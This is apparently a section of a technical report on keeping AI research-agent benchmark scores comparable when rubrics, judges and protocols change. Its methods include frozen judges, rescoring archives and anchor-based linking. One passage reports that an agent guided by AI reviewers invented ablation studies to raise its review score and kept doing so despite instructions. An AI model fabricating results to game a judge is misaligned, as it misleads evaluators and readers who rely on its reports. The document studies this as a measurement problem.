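To assess the effect of shortening outputs, a reader needs to know how many of each system's outputs each judge saw in shortened form. An average length is not enough, because one scaffold may produce far longer logs than another.

### Rubric and score range

Two reasonable rubrics can rank the same outputs differently. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe SurveyBench, a test of AI-written literature surveys. When a judge rated the surveys' content, a system called DeepResearch scored 4.42 out of 5 and LLM×MapReduce-V2 scored 4.20. When a model had to answer specific questions using only the surveys, DeepResearch scored 1.97 out of 10 and LLM×MapReduce-V2 scored 3.19.

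A change in score range is easier to adjust for if the evaluators kept the individual marks, but the change may not appear in the rubric. MLR-Bench's marks run from 1 to 10, while Lee and colleagues' scale starts at 0, which they give for a missing paper.

Some protocol changes shift scores but leave rankings mostly unchanged. *MLIRBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about compilers, had judges mark the same 900 stored answers from nine models under six conditions. One condition withheld the reference explanation from the judge, and another fixed the maximum marks for parts of the rubric. Using a different judge raised the models' scores by 1.21 to 6.67 points, but the top three models kept their order in all six conditions, and below them only models with adjacent ranks swapped places. These answers are much easier to check than an open-ended paper, so the result is encouraging mainly for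 benchmarks with detailed, factual rubrics.

### Averages and missing papers

The same scores can support a stronger or weaker conclusion depending on how evaluators combine them. Across three models and ten tasks, YouRA's papers scored 0.85 points higher on average than MLR-Agent's, and a test on the averages found that this difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). But YouRA scored higher in only 18 of the 30 matched cases and lower in 12, which is compatible with chance (p = 0.36). A few large wins account for much of its average lead. When judges compared the two papers directly, they preferred YouRA's in 83% of the comparisons that were not ties.

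Evaluators also have to decide which result counts when an agent can test its work more than once. *MLS-Bench* (2026) allows its five main models 20 actions and three tests, but allows ten additional models only eight actions and one test. It therefore reports only the first test result for those ten. Comparing these with the main models' first results is better than comparing them with the final ones, but the conditions are still unequal because a model with 20 actions can do more work before its first test.

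The way a report treats failed runs can reverse the direction of a result. Lee and colleagues' original model produced 31 papers in 60 attempts, and the model after two training cycles produced 50. The table applies three rules for failed runs to these attempts, and its middle row is calculated from their figures.

| Treatment of missing papers | Original model | After two cycles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
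| Score them 0, as Lee and colleagues did | 1.58 | 2.40 | +0.82 |
| Score them 1, the rubric's lowest mark | 2.07 | 2.57 | +0.50 |
| Leave them out | 3.07 | 2.88 | −0.19 |

Scoring missing papers as zero is reasonable, because an agent that delivers nothing is of little use. But the gain under this scoring comes from finishing more often, with no sign of better papers. The last row does not prove that the papers got worse either, because the later model may have finished harder tasks that the original never completed. A fair test of quality would compare only tasks that both models finished.

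On AstaBench, agents carry out a given research idea and a judge checks each report against a list. The average score across all runs rose from 0.053 to 0.067, while the average among delivered reports fell from 0.105 to 0.088. If the published results include the delivery rate, a reader can detect this by dividing the overall average by the share of runs that delivered a report.

### Which MLR-Bench scores can be compared?

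| Pair of scores | Comparable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| YouRA 4.20 and MLR-Agent 3.10, both with Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, as complete systems | Same tasks and judges, but different tools and token budgets |
| Sonnet 4.5 at 3.10 and Sonnet 4.6 at 4.42, both in MLR-Agent | Yes, within that scaffold | Same protocol; AI Scientist-v2 shows a gap of only 0.26 |
| Lee and colleagues' 1.58 and 2.40 | Yes, for completion and quality combined | Same protocol and the same rule for missing papers |
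| Lee and colleagues' 3.07 and 2.88 | No | The delivered papers come from different tasks |
| MLR-Agent's 4.70 in 2025 and 3.10 in 2026 | No | Different judges, materials and experiment-running model |
| YouRA's best score of 5.05 and Lee and colleagues' 2.40 | No | Different tasks, judges and hardware |

All the usable pairs come from within a single report. Woo and colleagues got theirs by rerunning both older scaffolds instead of copying the 2025 scores. They acknowledge that their new judges need to be checked separately against human reviewers, and that the systems have different tools and token budgets.

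### The AI Scientist's reviewer

The AI Scientist includes its own judge, the Automated Reviewer. This judge used GPT-4o in the first paper on the system, in 2024, and o4-mini in the 2026 paper by Yamada and colleagues. The agent's task also changed. The 2024 system started from working code that people had written for a particular topic, while the 2026 paper adds a version that writes its own code from scratch. A difference between average scores in the two papers would therefore reflect both the new judge and the harder starting point.

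A judge can match human accuracy and still make different decisions from people. Yamada and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of accepted and rejected papers that a reviewer classifies correctly. The Automated Reviewer reached 66% on papers from 2025, the same as human committees in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment. But the error rates were reversed. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for humans, and rejected 17% of the accepted papers, compared with 52% for humans.

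At these rates, the Automated Reviewer accepted about two thirds of the sampled papers, whereas the conference had accepted 44% of them. An agent's papers would therefore look far more publishable under this reviewer than under a human committee with the same balanced accuracy.

### PaperBench in full and code-only form

Scores on PaperBench's reproduction tasks, which aren't open-ended, also depend on which variant is used. In the full variant, the evaluators run the submitted code in a clean environment, and the judge also checks whether the results match the paper. The Code-Dev variant grades only the code, without running it. It is cheaper, and its scores should usually be higher, because it doesn't penalize plausible code that crashes or gives the wrong result. The gap between the variants depends on how often that happens, so no fixed correction can convert one score to the other.

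Even two full-form scores may differ in protocol. Chen and colleagues, who developed AiScientist, used the official procedure with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and their best system scored 33.7%. They also quote the original benchmark's figure of 41% for machine learning PhDs. These two scores don't reliably measure how close agents are to people, because the human figure comes from a 2025 evaluation, before GPT-5.4 existed, and the people had 48 hours while the agents had 24.

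### Why a benchmark cannot simply stay the same

Keeping every part of a protocol fixed would avoid these problems, but a fixed benchmark gets worse with age. Its tasks leak, people find errors in it, and good systems eventually score too close together to tell apart.

MLR-Bench's proposal scores were saturated from the start. The Claude judge gave an overall score of 8 to all 201 proposals from o4-mini and to every proposal from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a better model could hardly stand out on this scale. A stricter rubric might reveal the difference, but its scores would not be comparable with the earlier ones.

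Errors in the test environment can also limit comparison between reports. Lee and colleagues ran the reference solutions for ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, in their own environment. Only 80.4% passed, partly because of different software packages and a time limit on the scorer. They conclude that this "limits comparison with scores obtained in other environments". Fixing the environment could raise every agent's score even if no agent had improved.

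The dilemma is less severe for repairs that apply after the agent has handed in its work, such as a new rubric, scale, averaging rule or treatment of failed runs. If the evaluators kept the outputs, they can mark them again under the new rules and recalculate the old scores without rerunning the agent, even if its model has been withdrawn.

New tasks, tools and scaffolds change the work an agent does, so rescoring an old agent's output cannot show what it would have done with them. When only some tasks have leaked, evaluators can still compare old and new agents on the rest. That comparison is less precise and may favour one kind of research, but it keeps part of the series comparable.

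### Version numbers, overlaps and reruns

The easiest precaution is to change the version number whenever a protocol change could give an unchanged agent a different score. Readers can at least tell from PaperBench's Code-Dev label that Code-Dev is a different test. The three MLR-Bench reports have no such label. But a version number only prevents false comparisons, and if maintainers issue a new one for every small repair, they will end up with many short series of scores that cannot be joined. Collecting repairs into occasional releases is usually better, unless an error is serious enough to make the current scores misleading.

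To link scores from two versions of a protocol, evaluators need to run the same models under both. The difference between a model's two scores estimates the effect of the change. One model is not enough, because the effect can differ between models. Suppose an evaluator moved from MLR-Agent to AI Scientist-v2 and ran only Sonnet 4.5 under both. Based on its scores, the evaluator would add 0.52 points to every old result. This correction would give Sonnet 4.6 a score of 4.94, but its actual score was 3.88. Running several models, weak and strong, under both protocols would at least show that no single correction works.

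Grading the same systems under both an old and a new protocol is expensive. Grading one system on all 20 PaperBench tasks cost the AiScientist team about $832, more than three times the $244 it cost to run their cheaper agent on them. At that rate, grading three runs of each of five systems would cost about $12,500 per protocol.

Rerunning the old systems under the new protocol gives the most direct comparison, as long as their models are still available. If a provider has withdrawn the old model, the evaluator can instead run the new agent under the old protocol, provided that the old tasks, tools and judge remain available. The evaluator can also connect the old model's score to the new results through a chain, by running the new test on a still-available model that was tested alongside the old one. Each link in the chain adds error. If each link is uncertain by 0.4 points and the errors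 are independent, a chain of four links is uncertain by about 0.8 points.

Open-weight models are useful for comparing an old protocol with a new one because no provider can withdraw a copy that an evaluator has already downloaded. They may respond to a new scaffold differently from the strongest commercial models, so they work best as part of a mixed group. Evaluators have to run commercial models under both protocols before the models are retired, which may mean paying for a second set of runs before anyone knows whether the new protocol will last.

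## Does keeping one judge fixed make scores comparable?

When the same judge version scores two systems, its severity cancels out of the comparison. To preserve this across years, an evaluator can use a frozen judge, which is one version applied unchanged to every system and date being compared. Freezing the judge addresses only the J term of a score, so differences in compute budget, tasks and scaffold remain.

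### What has to be frozen

Producing a score takes several steps, and a change in any of them can change the result.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that make up the model |
| Prompt | Gives the rubric and all other instructions |
| Decoding settings | Control how the model picks each word, including how random the choice is |
| Input processing | Turns the paper, code and logs into text and cuts what does not fit |
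| Parser | Finds the score in the model's reply |
| Aggregation | Combines repeated reviews, criteria or judges into one number |

Input processing is easy to overlook, but it can affect how well the same model reviews papers. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used one model to review papers in two text formats. When they extracted the text from the finished PDF, the reviews scored 0.575 on a 0-to-1 quality measure. When they converted the LaTeX source instead, the conversion broke tables and formulas, the reviewer misreported numbers, and the score fell to 0.463.

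Some judges also search the literature. In *DeepReview*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the judge DeepReviewer-14B. The most thorough of its three modes looks up related work in a live database before assessing novelty. Even with unchanged weights, this mode may score the same paper differently next year because the database has grown. To keep the judge fixed, an evaluator would also have to save the search results or a copy of the database.

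### Stored weights, dated releases and bare names

Open weights give the strongest guarantee that the judge stays fixed, because nobody else can alter or withdraw a copy the evaluator has downloaded. New chips or software may still change the arithmetic slightly, so it helps to store the software too and to rescore a few old papers now and then as a check.

A dated commercial release, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, identifies one model, but the provider still controls it. Google promises only that its stable models "usually don't change". Users reported in 2025 that Google had silently redirected requests for the March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the May preview. Settings can change too. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the newest version of its API rejects any request that sets the temperature, which controls randomness. A protocol that fixes the temperature would fail there,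 even with a model still on sale.

A model name alone may not identify a fixed set of weights. OpenAI uses the name chat-latest for whichever model ChatGPT currently offers its paying users, and it switched the name to a newer model on 7 October 2026. If a report gives only a name like this, readers can't tell which model was the judge.

Commercial judges also disappear. These are the providers' policies as of December 2026.

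| Provider | Minimum notice of retirement | Example of a judge | Retirement date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2026 |
| OpenAI | 6 months, 3 for specialized variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5 mini | 11 December 2026 |
| Google | 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not before 16 October 2026 |

Anthropic has retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the two original MLR-Bench judges, so evaluators can no longer rerun the original pair using Anthropic's own service. The five Claude models from 2025 that Anthropic has retired lasted 12 to 14 months from the dates in their names. OpenAI's models have lasted a little longer. GPT-5 mini will have had 16 months, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 18 months to o4-mini, the model behind The AI Scientist's reviewer. On this record, an evaluator comparing agents two years apart can't count on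 having the same commercial judge at both dates.

OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models and hopes to make them available again. It also lists the loss of models for comparative studies as a downside of retirement. Neither company's offer is firm enough for evaluators to count on using the same judge for a whole series of scores.

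### DeepReviewer on papers from six systems

DeepReviewer-14B is an example of a frozen judge with stored weights. Zhu, Yang and colleagues built it by training Phi-4, an open-weight model, on 13,378 ICLR submissions from 2024 and 2025 and their human reviews. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) used it to score papers from their own agent and five earlier agents. Their agent, Jr. AI Scientist, receives a published paper and its code, looks for a way to improve the method, runs experiments and writes up the result.

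| System | Papers | Average rating (1–10) | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v1 | 10 | 3.30 | 2.00–4.25 |
| AI-Researcher | 7 | 3.25 | 2.50–4.25 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 3 | 2.75 | 2.50–3.25 |
| CycleResearcher-12B | 6 | 3.92 | 3.00–5.00 |
| Zochi | 2 | 4.50 | 4.00–5.00 |
| Jr. AI Scientist | 3 | 5.75 | 5.00–6.25 |

This is much better than collecting six scores from six reports, because the same judge scored every paper. No rival's best paper scored higher than the worst of the three from Jr. AI Scientist. The comparison also takes little compute to repeat, since the judge runs on a single GPU. A team with a new agent could download the same weights and add a row, if it used the same mode and settings.

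Even with one fixed judge, the systems worked under different conditions. Jr. AI Scientist started from a good human paper and working code, which some rivals lacked. An author who knew the field also picked each of its three papers from six candidates. All 18 candidates averaged 5.30, so the selection raised its average by 0.45 points. The rivals' papers were public, and the systems' developers may have selected those too.

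The judge is also imprecise. On ICLR papers, its ratings correlate at only 0.36 to 0.40 with the average human rating and differ from it by about 0.9 points on average. That may be accurate enough to separate systems whose averages are three points apart, but not to choose between similar papers. In one group of six candidates, two papers scored 6.25 and 6.50 while the author's choice scored 6. When Miyai and colleagues read the two higher-scoring papers, they found more invented numbers and claims in them. Because DeepReviewer reads only the paper, keeping it as the fixed judge means later agents' results won't be checked against the code either.

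### A judge that is weaker than the work

An evaluator who freezes a judge in 2025 may still be using it in 2027 on much better agents. The clearest warning comes from *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026), which tested Omni-Judge, an inexpensive open model trained to compare answers to olympiad mathematics problems with reference answers. Five models attempted 4,181 problems, and Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini each marked all the answers.

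| Model | Correct according to Omni-Judge | Correct according to GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro ties with GPT-5 under one judge and leads it by more than five points under the other. To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. After they excluded cases where the problem or its reference answer was faulty, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, usually because it treated equal expressions as different.

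That figure is a share of the disagreements. The two judges agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers. But keeping a judge fixed doesn't cancel out its errors when its severity depends on the system and the difficulty of the work, as Omni-Judge's did. On the easiest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge marked Gemini 3 Pro 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did. On the hardest quarter, it marked Gemini 3 Pro 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, but Kimi K2 Thinking 3.9 points higher.

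The study covers only mathematics with reference answers, so the 96.4% is not an estimate for research papers. But the mechanism seems likely to carry over. A judge that cannot follow an unusual proof or experiment may mark it wrong, and stronger agents will probably produce more such work. OpenAI is scheduled to retire the better of the two judges in December 2026, while anyone can keep using the worse one.

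### The shelf life of a trained judge

To study how quickly a judge goes out of date, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, simulated the passage of time with two groups of models. The older, weaker group solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard mathematics problems at the first attempt, and the newer, stronger group solved 42% to 50%. The team trained judges on one group's answers and tested them on both groups' answers. In each test, the judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model and had to pick the better one.

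The team trained nine judges on the older answers, using three base models and three training methods, and all nine were less accurate on the newer answers. Part of that drop may be because strong models make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find harder to spot. So the team also trained judges on the newer answers and tested them on those same answers. These judges did better than the original ones in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points, so some of the loss came from outdated training.

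In the reverse test, which matters when replacing a judge, judges trained on newer answers marked the old ones almost as accurately as the old judges did, and sometimes more accurately. For two of the three base models, continuing to train an old judge on new answers also removed most of its disadvantage on those answers.

These results apply most directly to judges like DeepReviewer, which learned from a fixed collection of papers, and less to a general model that follows a rubric. The test also had judges pick the better of two answers rather than give a score, so it does not measure changes in how harshly a judge scores.

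### A full scale and an old idea of novelty

A fixed judge also cannot show that later agents have improved if it already gives nearly every proposal an 8, as the Claude judge did on MLR-Bench. A pass rate reaches this limit sooner. When Vats and colleagues had an agent revise 30 papers, their reviewer gave 12 of the originals a 6 or more, and every paper reached 6 at its best revision. Further progress could not raise the pass rate above 100%, although a threshold of 7 still separated 14 of the papers from the other 16.

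Novelty is harder to handle because what counts as new changes over time. A judge with knowledge up to 2025 may reward a 2027 agent for an idea published in 2026. Live search would catch this, but the judge would no longer be fixed. Vats and colleagues limit their reviewer's search to work published at least three months before the paper's submission. Without that limit, the reviewer criticized papers for not citing work that came out after they were written.

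With a date limit, the judge treats papers from different years alike in one sense, since it assesses whether each was new in its own time. But the difficulty of being new can still change. If a field becomes crowded, an equally able agent may score lower. Evaluators who want to track the quality of experiments over several years may do better to report novelty as a separate score.

### When the judge becomes the target

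A fixed judge gives developers something to optimize against. They can score hundreds of drafts and keep those the judge scores highest, or train an agent on its scores. This is easiest when the judge's weights are public, because nobody can see or limit how often a developer runs it.

In AppliedScientist, Vats and colleagues had an agent revise 25 rejected and 5 borderline ICLR papers five times each, running new experiments as well as rewriting. In the main test, the original human reviews guided the first revision. The team's AI reviewer then scored each version, and the agent received the review and score before writing the next. An outside system, Stanford Reviewer, also scored every version, but the agent did not receive its reviews.

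| Reviewer | Original papers | Best revision of each | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer that guided the agent | 5.37 | 6.53 | 1.16 |
| Stanford Reviewer | 5.50 | 6.15 | 0.65 |

Scores rose a little over half as much under the outside reviewer, Stanford Reviewer, as under the guiding reviewer. Vats and colleagues conclude that the papers really improved, and the rise under Stanford Reviewer is decent evidence for that. But the 0.51-point gap between the two gains may partly reflect changes that raised only the guiding reviewer's scores. It may also reflect a difference in how widely the two reviewers spread their scores, so it is not a clean measure of optimization toward the guiding reviewer.

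Choosing the best of five revisions inflates both gains. The team lists every score the guiding reviewer gave to ten randomly chosen papers. Those papers averaged 5.3 before revision, 5.8 in the final round, and 6.6 counting each paper's highest score. The gain on these ten papers is therefore 1.3 points using the highest scores, but 0.5 using the final ones.

The guiding reviewer's scores rose much less for an unguided agent that criticized its own drafts using the same instructions each time. The reviews may have been helpful, or the guided agent may have learned what this reviewer scores highly. Stanford Reviewer could have helped separate these explanations, but the team did not run it on the unguided papers.

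Optimizing for a judge's score can also reward false results. Miyai and colleagues let AI reviewers comment on their agent's drafts. When a reviewer asked for more ablation studies, the agent often invented them, and its review score went up. Telling the agent not to invent data did not fully stop this. A judge that sees the logs might catch the invented studies. A second judge that the developers never consult adds some protection, though it may share the first judge's biases.

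### Marking the whole archive again

An evaluator can instead keep the outputs fixed, storing every paper with its code and logs. When a better judge becomes available, it scores the old and new outputs together, so its severity cancels out of the comparison, as a fixed judge's does.

The invented laboratory, whose score fell from 5.6 to 5.2, could rescore its 2025 papers with the new judge if it had kept them. Suppose they average 4.6. The later agent would then be 0.6 points better by the new judge's standard, and the apparent decline would have come from the change of judge. The laboratory would still have to account for the different compute budget.

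Rescoring costs

outputs × repeats × price per scoring

For 500 papers, five repeats and an assumed price of $0.50, that comes to $1,250. The bill grows if the evaluator rescores everything each year. With n new outputs a year, the number of outputs marked after T years is n × T(T + 1)/2. At 100 papers a year for five years, the evaluator marks 1,500 papers instead of 500 and spends $3,750 instead of $1,250. Detailed grading costs far more, about $62,400 to mark those 1,500 once each at the roughly $41.60 per output that the AiScientist team paid on PaperBench.

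The shelf-life results support this approach, since newer judges lost little accuracy on older answers. Rescoring with a newer judge also helps when agents have been optimized to score well with a particular judge, because no agent can have trained against a judge that did not yet exist.

Its main weakness is that it changes scores that have already been published. The laboratory's 5.6 becomes a 4.6, and another new judge may change it again in 2028. Old rankings may change as well. Readers who quoted the first figure will be confused unless the laboratory keeps every earlier set of scores and labels each with its judge version.

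If the old papers were online, a newer judge's training data may also include them, along with reviews or news of what became of them. Guo found that Claude Opus 4.6 accepted every paper it reported recognizing, so recognition could raise the older agent's scores. Training on later work could instead lower them by making a once-original idea look familiar. Limiting search by date doesn't remove this information from the model. The best precaution is to keep part of the archive unpublished and check whether the new judge treats the public part differently.

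### When to freeze, rescore or do both

Freezing the judge is enough for a comparison that lasts a few months. The judge is unlikely to become too weak in that time, and a date-stamped commercial release will usually remain available. The evaluator should still check that scores are not clustering at one end of the scale and, if possible, prevent the agents' developers from accessing the judge.

A series that runs for several years needs its earlier outputs rescored with a new judge, because the frozen judge will probably become too weak or, if it is commercial, unavailable. Rescoring is also the better choice as soon as there is evidence that developers have optimized against the old judge. It requires that the outputs were stored from the start.

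When a claim about progress matters, it is worth using both a frozen open-weight judge and a new, stronger one. If both score the later agent higher, the claim does not depend on the choice between them. If they rank the agents differently, experts can read a sample of the papers behind the difference, as Ballon and colleagues' mathematicians did with 100 answers. With a commercial judge, the old and new versions have to score the same papers before the provider retires the old one, and Anthropic's policy may leave only 60 days to do it.

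## How can anchor outputs link scores from different judges?

Rescoring every old paper with each new judge gives a clean comparison, but it is expensive when the grading is detailed or done by people. Linking is cheaper because the new judge rescores only a small set of old papers, called anchor outputs. The evaluator then uses the change in their scores to convert the new judge's other scores to the old scale. At the $41.60 per output that the AiScientist team paid on PaperBench, scoring 24 anchors would cost about $1,000, compared with $20,800 for an archive of 500 papers. The old judge doesn't need to be available, as long as the evaluator stored its score for each anchor.

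### Rescoring old exam answers

Exam boards face the same problem when they set an essay question again a year later. If the average mark falls, the candidates may be weaker or the raters stricter. Repeating the question can't separate these explanations, because both the answers and the raters are new. So the board also has the new raters score a sample of the old answers. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) calls this trend scoring. The sample may contain equal numbers of answers from each score category, which gives more information about rare scores, or it may match the original score distribution.

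Li and Brown applied trend scoring to a widely used English test in *A Trend-Scoring Study for the TOEFL iBT Speaking and Writing Sections* (2013). Raters marked random samples of answers from an earlier sitting, and Li and Brown compared the new marks with the original ones.

Skipping this step can make the link inaccurate. In *Equating a Mixed-Format Test*, Liao studied an exam with multiple-choice and written questions. Linking scores through both kinds of question without rescoring the written answers produced a large error. Linking through the multiple-choice questions alone still left an error of more than half a mark. Rescoring with one rater gave similar results to rescoring with two.

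*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) suggests linking two versions of a model leaderboard through questions that appear in both, which can adjust for a change in the questions. To adjust for a change of judge, both judges have to score the same answers.

### Three ways to convert a score

Let x be a score from the new judge. M_old and M_new are the anchors' average scores under the old and new judges, and D_old and D_new are the standard deviations of those scores.

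Mean linking adds the difference between the averages:

x + (M_old − M_new)

This assumes that the new judge is stricter or more lenient by the same amount on every paper. Linear linking also adjusts for how widely each judge spreads its scores:

M_old + (D_old / D_new) × (x − M_new)

Monotone linking allows any curve on which a higher new score never converts to a lower old one. One version, equipercentile linking, matches scores by rank. If 70% of the anchors score below 5 under the new judge and 70% score below 6 under the old judge, a new 5 converts to an old 6. Such a curve can correct for a judge that is harsh only at the top of the scale, but fitting it takes more anchors because there is more to estimate.

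### Converting the 5.2

The invented laboratory's agents scored 5.6 in 2025 and 5.2 in 2026, under different judges. Suppose the laboratory stored 24 papers of varied quality in 2025. These anchors have a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 under the old judge, and 4.4 and 0.8 under the new one. Linear linking converts the 2026 score to

5.0 + (1.0/0.8) × (5.2 − 4.4) = 6.0

The apparent fall of 0.4 points becomes a rise of 0.4. Mean linking gives 5.8, a rise of only 0.2, because it doesn't adjust for the new judge's narrower spread of scores.

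The conversion is itself an estimate from 24 papers. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the standard error of a linear conversion is about

D_old × √[(1 − r)(2 + (1 + r)z²) / n]

where n is the number of anchors, r is the correlation between the two judges' scores for them, and z is how many standard deviations the converted score lies from the anchors' mean. Here z is 1. With r at 0.7, close to the correlation Guo found between the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, the standard error is 0.22 and the 95% margin is about 0.4.

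The 2026 score is therefore between 5.6 and 6.4 on the old scale, before counting the noise in the two agents' averages. A real decline looks unlikely, but the laboratory can't rule out that nothing changed. With 100 anchors, the margin would shrink to about 0.2.

Linking removes only the difference in judge severity, the J term. The laboratory also changed its compute budget, and the 0.4-point rise still includes the effect of that change. Suppose its agent gains 0.5 points per doubling of compute. If the laboratory doubled the budget, the extra compute accounts for more than the whole rise, but if it halved the budget, the agent improved by about 0.9 points at equal compute. Adding anchors can't measure the effect of compute, because an anchor is a finished paper and its budget never changes. To measure it, the laboratory would have to run the same agent at both budgets.

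### Estimating the severity of many judges

When many judges have each scored only some of the papers, an evaluator can estimate all their severities together with a many-facet Rasch model. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, give the standard equation:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

P_k is the probability that a judge gives mark k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the mark just below it. θ is the paper's quality, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, α is the judge's severity, and τ_k is the difficulty of moving up to mark k. Software finds the values that best fit all the marks at once. If a judge gave low marks because they happened to receive weak papers, the fit does not attribute those marks to severity, because it also uses other judges' marks for the same papers. Raising α by one unit divides the odds of mark k rather than mark k−1 by about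 2.7 for any paper.

Scores from different judges can be linked only if the judges score some of the same papers, and anchors can serve as those shared papers. To put a new judge on an existing scale, the evaluator fixes the anchors' θ values and estimates the new judge's α. Sachdeva and Boudol used this method to place nine language models, which rated online comments for hate speech, on a scale built from human ratings.

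This model assigns each judge a single severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) warns that it may be unrealistic to assume a rater is equally severe on everything they score.

### When the order has changed

A conversion can fail completely if the new judge values different qualities. Suppose half of 24 anchors are sound but unoriginal, and the other half are original but flawed. The old judge might score the first half higher, while the new judge scores the second half higher.

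| Anchors | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| 12 sound but unoriginal papers | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 12 original but flawed papers | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Average | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The averages and spreads are the same, so mean and linear linking both leave every score unchanged. If the 2026 agent writes only sound but unoriginal papers, the new judge gives it 4.0 and the converted score is also 4.0, but the old judge would have given it 6.0.

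Monotone linking can't fix this either, because a curve that never falls can't convert a 4 to a 6 and also a 6 to a 4. The closest it can get is to convert every score to 5. Comparing the judges' scores on each anchor would reveal the reversal.

### Better averages, poor individual scores

Real judges rarely swap their preferences this neatly, so how well linking works is partly an empirical question. Sunkavalli tested it on the student essays, using human-scored anchors to convert each judge's scores to the human scale. The typical error on other essays was 191 points out of 1,000 before conversion. Mean linking reduced it to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. With 100 anchors, linear linking did slightly better at 154, and equipercentile linking did worse at 178 because it overfitted the anchors.

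The first ten anchors produced most of the available improvement, but most of the error remained even after a hundred. Calibration worked much better for group averages. Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 had lowered the average by 133 points. After Sunkavalli calibrated each version on 100 essays, the false decline shrank to 0.1 points on average, and to within 13 points in 95% of trials.

Pass marks fall between these cases. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. Mean linking with 100 anchors cut this to 10% but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified. An evaluator could use a conversion like this to compare two agents' averages, but not to decide which individual papers deserve acceptance.

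### An audit before switching judges

Zhang and Yang propose checking whether a conversion makes sense before attempting one. Their audit uses 48 research proposals as anchors (12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary) and takes about 200 calls to the judge models. The evaluator asks three questions in a fixed order.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge still tell proposals apart? | More than half get the same score, or sound ones lead flawed ones by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new judge |
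| Has the order changed? | The two versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself when repeated | Rescore the old outputs, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the general level moved? | More than 10% of proposals cross the acceptance line of 6 | Calibrate, meaning convert scores with the anchors |

The order of the questions matters because a conversion cannot restore a lost ranking and is useless if the new judge gives nearly everything the same score. In the audit, Mistral-Small 3.2 fails at the first question. It scored the sound anchors only 0.24 standard deviations above the flawed ones and gave almost all the proposals the same score. An evaluator who checked only the average would have seen it as a more lenient judge and corrected for that.

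Both warning signs for the first question are needed. When Zhang and Yang redrew the anchors at random, Mistral's lead fell below 0.30 in only 51% of the draws, so that test alone was unreliable. The other sign, the concentration of scores, was unmistakable.

The thresholds were set by convention after some of the data had been seen, then tested on two pairs of commercial models. 12.5% of the anchors crossed the acceptance line when the judge changed from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and 16.7% did between the two DeepSeek models. Both newer judges still separated sound anchors from flawed ones, so the recommendation for both pairs was to calibrate.

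Zhang and Yang then had both GPT versions score 220 other proposals. The newer version was stricter by 0.73 standard deviations, compared with the 0.45 estimated from the anchors, and 33% of the proposals crossed the cutoff. Converting the scores reduced this to 19%. It did not change which proposals were in the top 30%, because an increasing conversion keeps them in the same order. They did not run this check on DeepSeek.

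These two checks support the audit less than they first appear to, because they tested only the thresholds for telling proposals apart and for crossing the line. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree and equals 1 when they match, was 0.85 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. That is lower than the agreement between repeated runs of the same model, which was 0.89 for GPT-5.4 and 0.92 for GPT-5.5. Read literally, the second question would therefore have led to rescoring, not calibration, as it would for all three open-weight upgrades. Because almost every upgrade fails this rule, it doesn't help much in choosing between the two actions, and evaluators probably need to decide how large a loss of agreement they can accept.

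### Why correcting the average fixed so little

Zhang and Yang also tested linear conversions by fitting a straight line to 24 anchors to predict the new version's scores from the old version's. To pass, the line had to remove at least two thirds of the average gap between the two versions' scores on other proposals.

Fitting a line to the anchor scores failed for both Qwen and Gemma. For Qwen, the line overcorrected, leaving a slightly larger gap in the opposite direction. For Gemma, the gap grew from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations. Gemma 3 had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to establish how scores outside it should change, and the fitted line was far too steep.

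To see whether better anchors would help, they refitted the line 200 times on random samples of the 220 proposals.

| Proposals used to fit the line | Qwen: median share of gap removed | Qwen: samples that passed | Gemma: median share of gap removed | Gemma: samples that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 64% | 47% | 9% | 15% |
| 80 | 81% | 77% | 25% | 23% |

Representative anchors mostly solved the problem with the average for Qwen, but even 80 of them usually failed for Gemma. Gemma 4 was stricter than its predecessor on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so a conversion that suited one group could make scores for the other less accurate.

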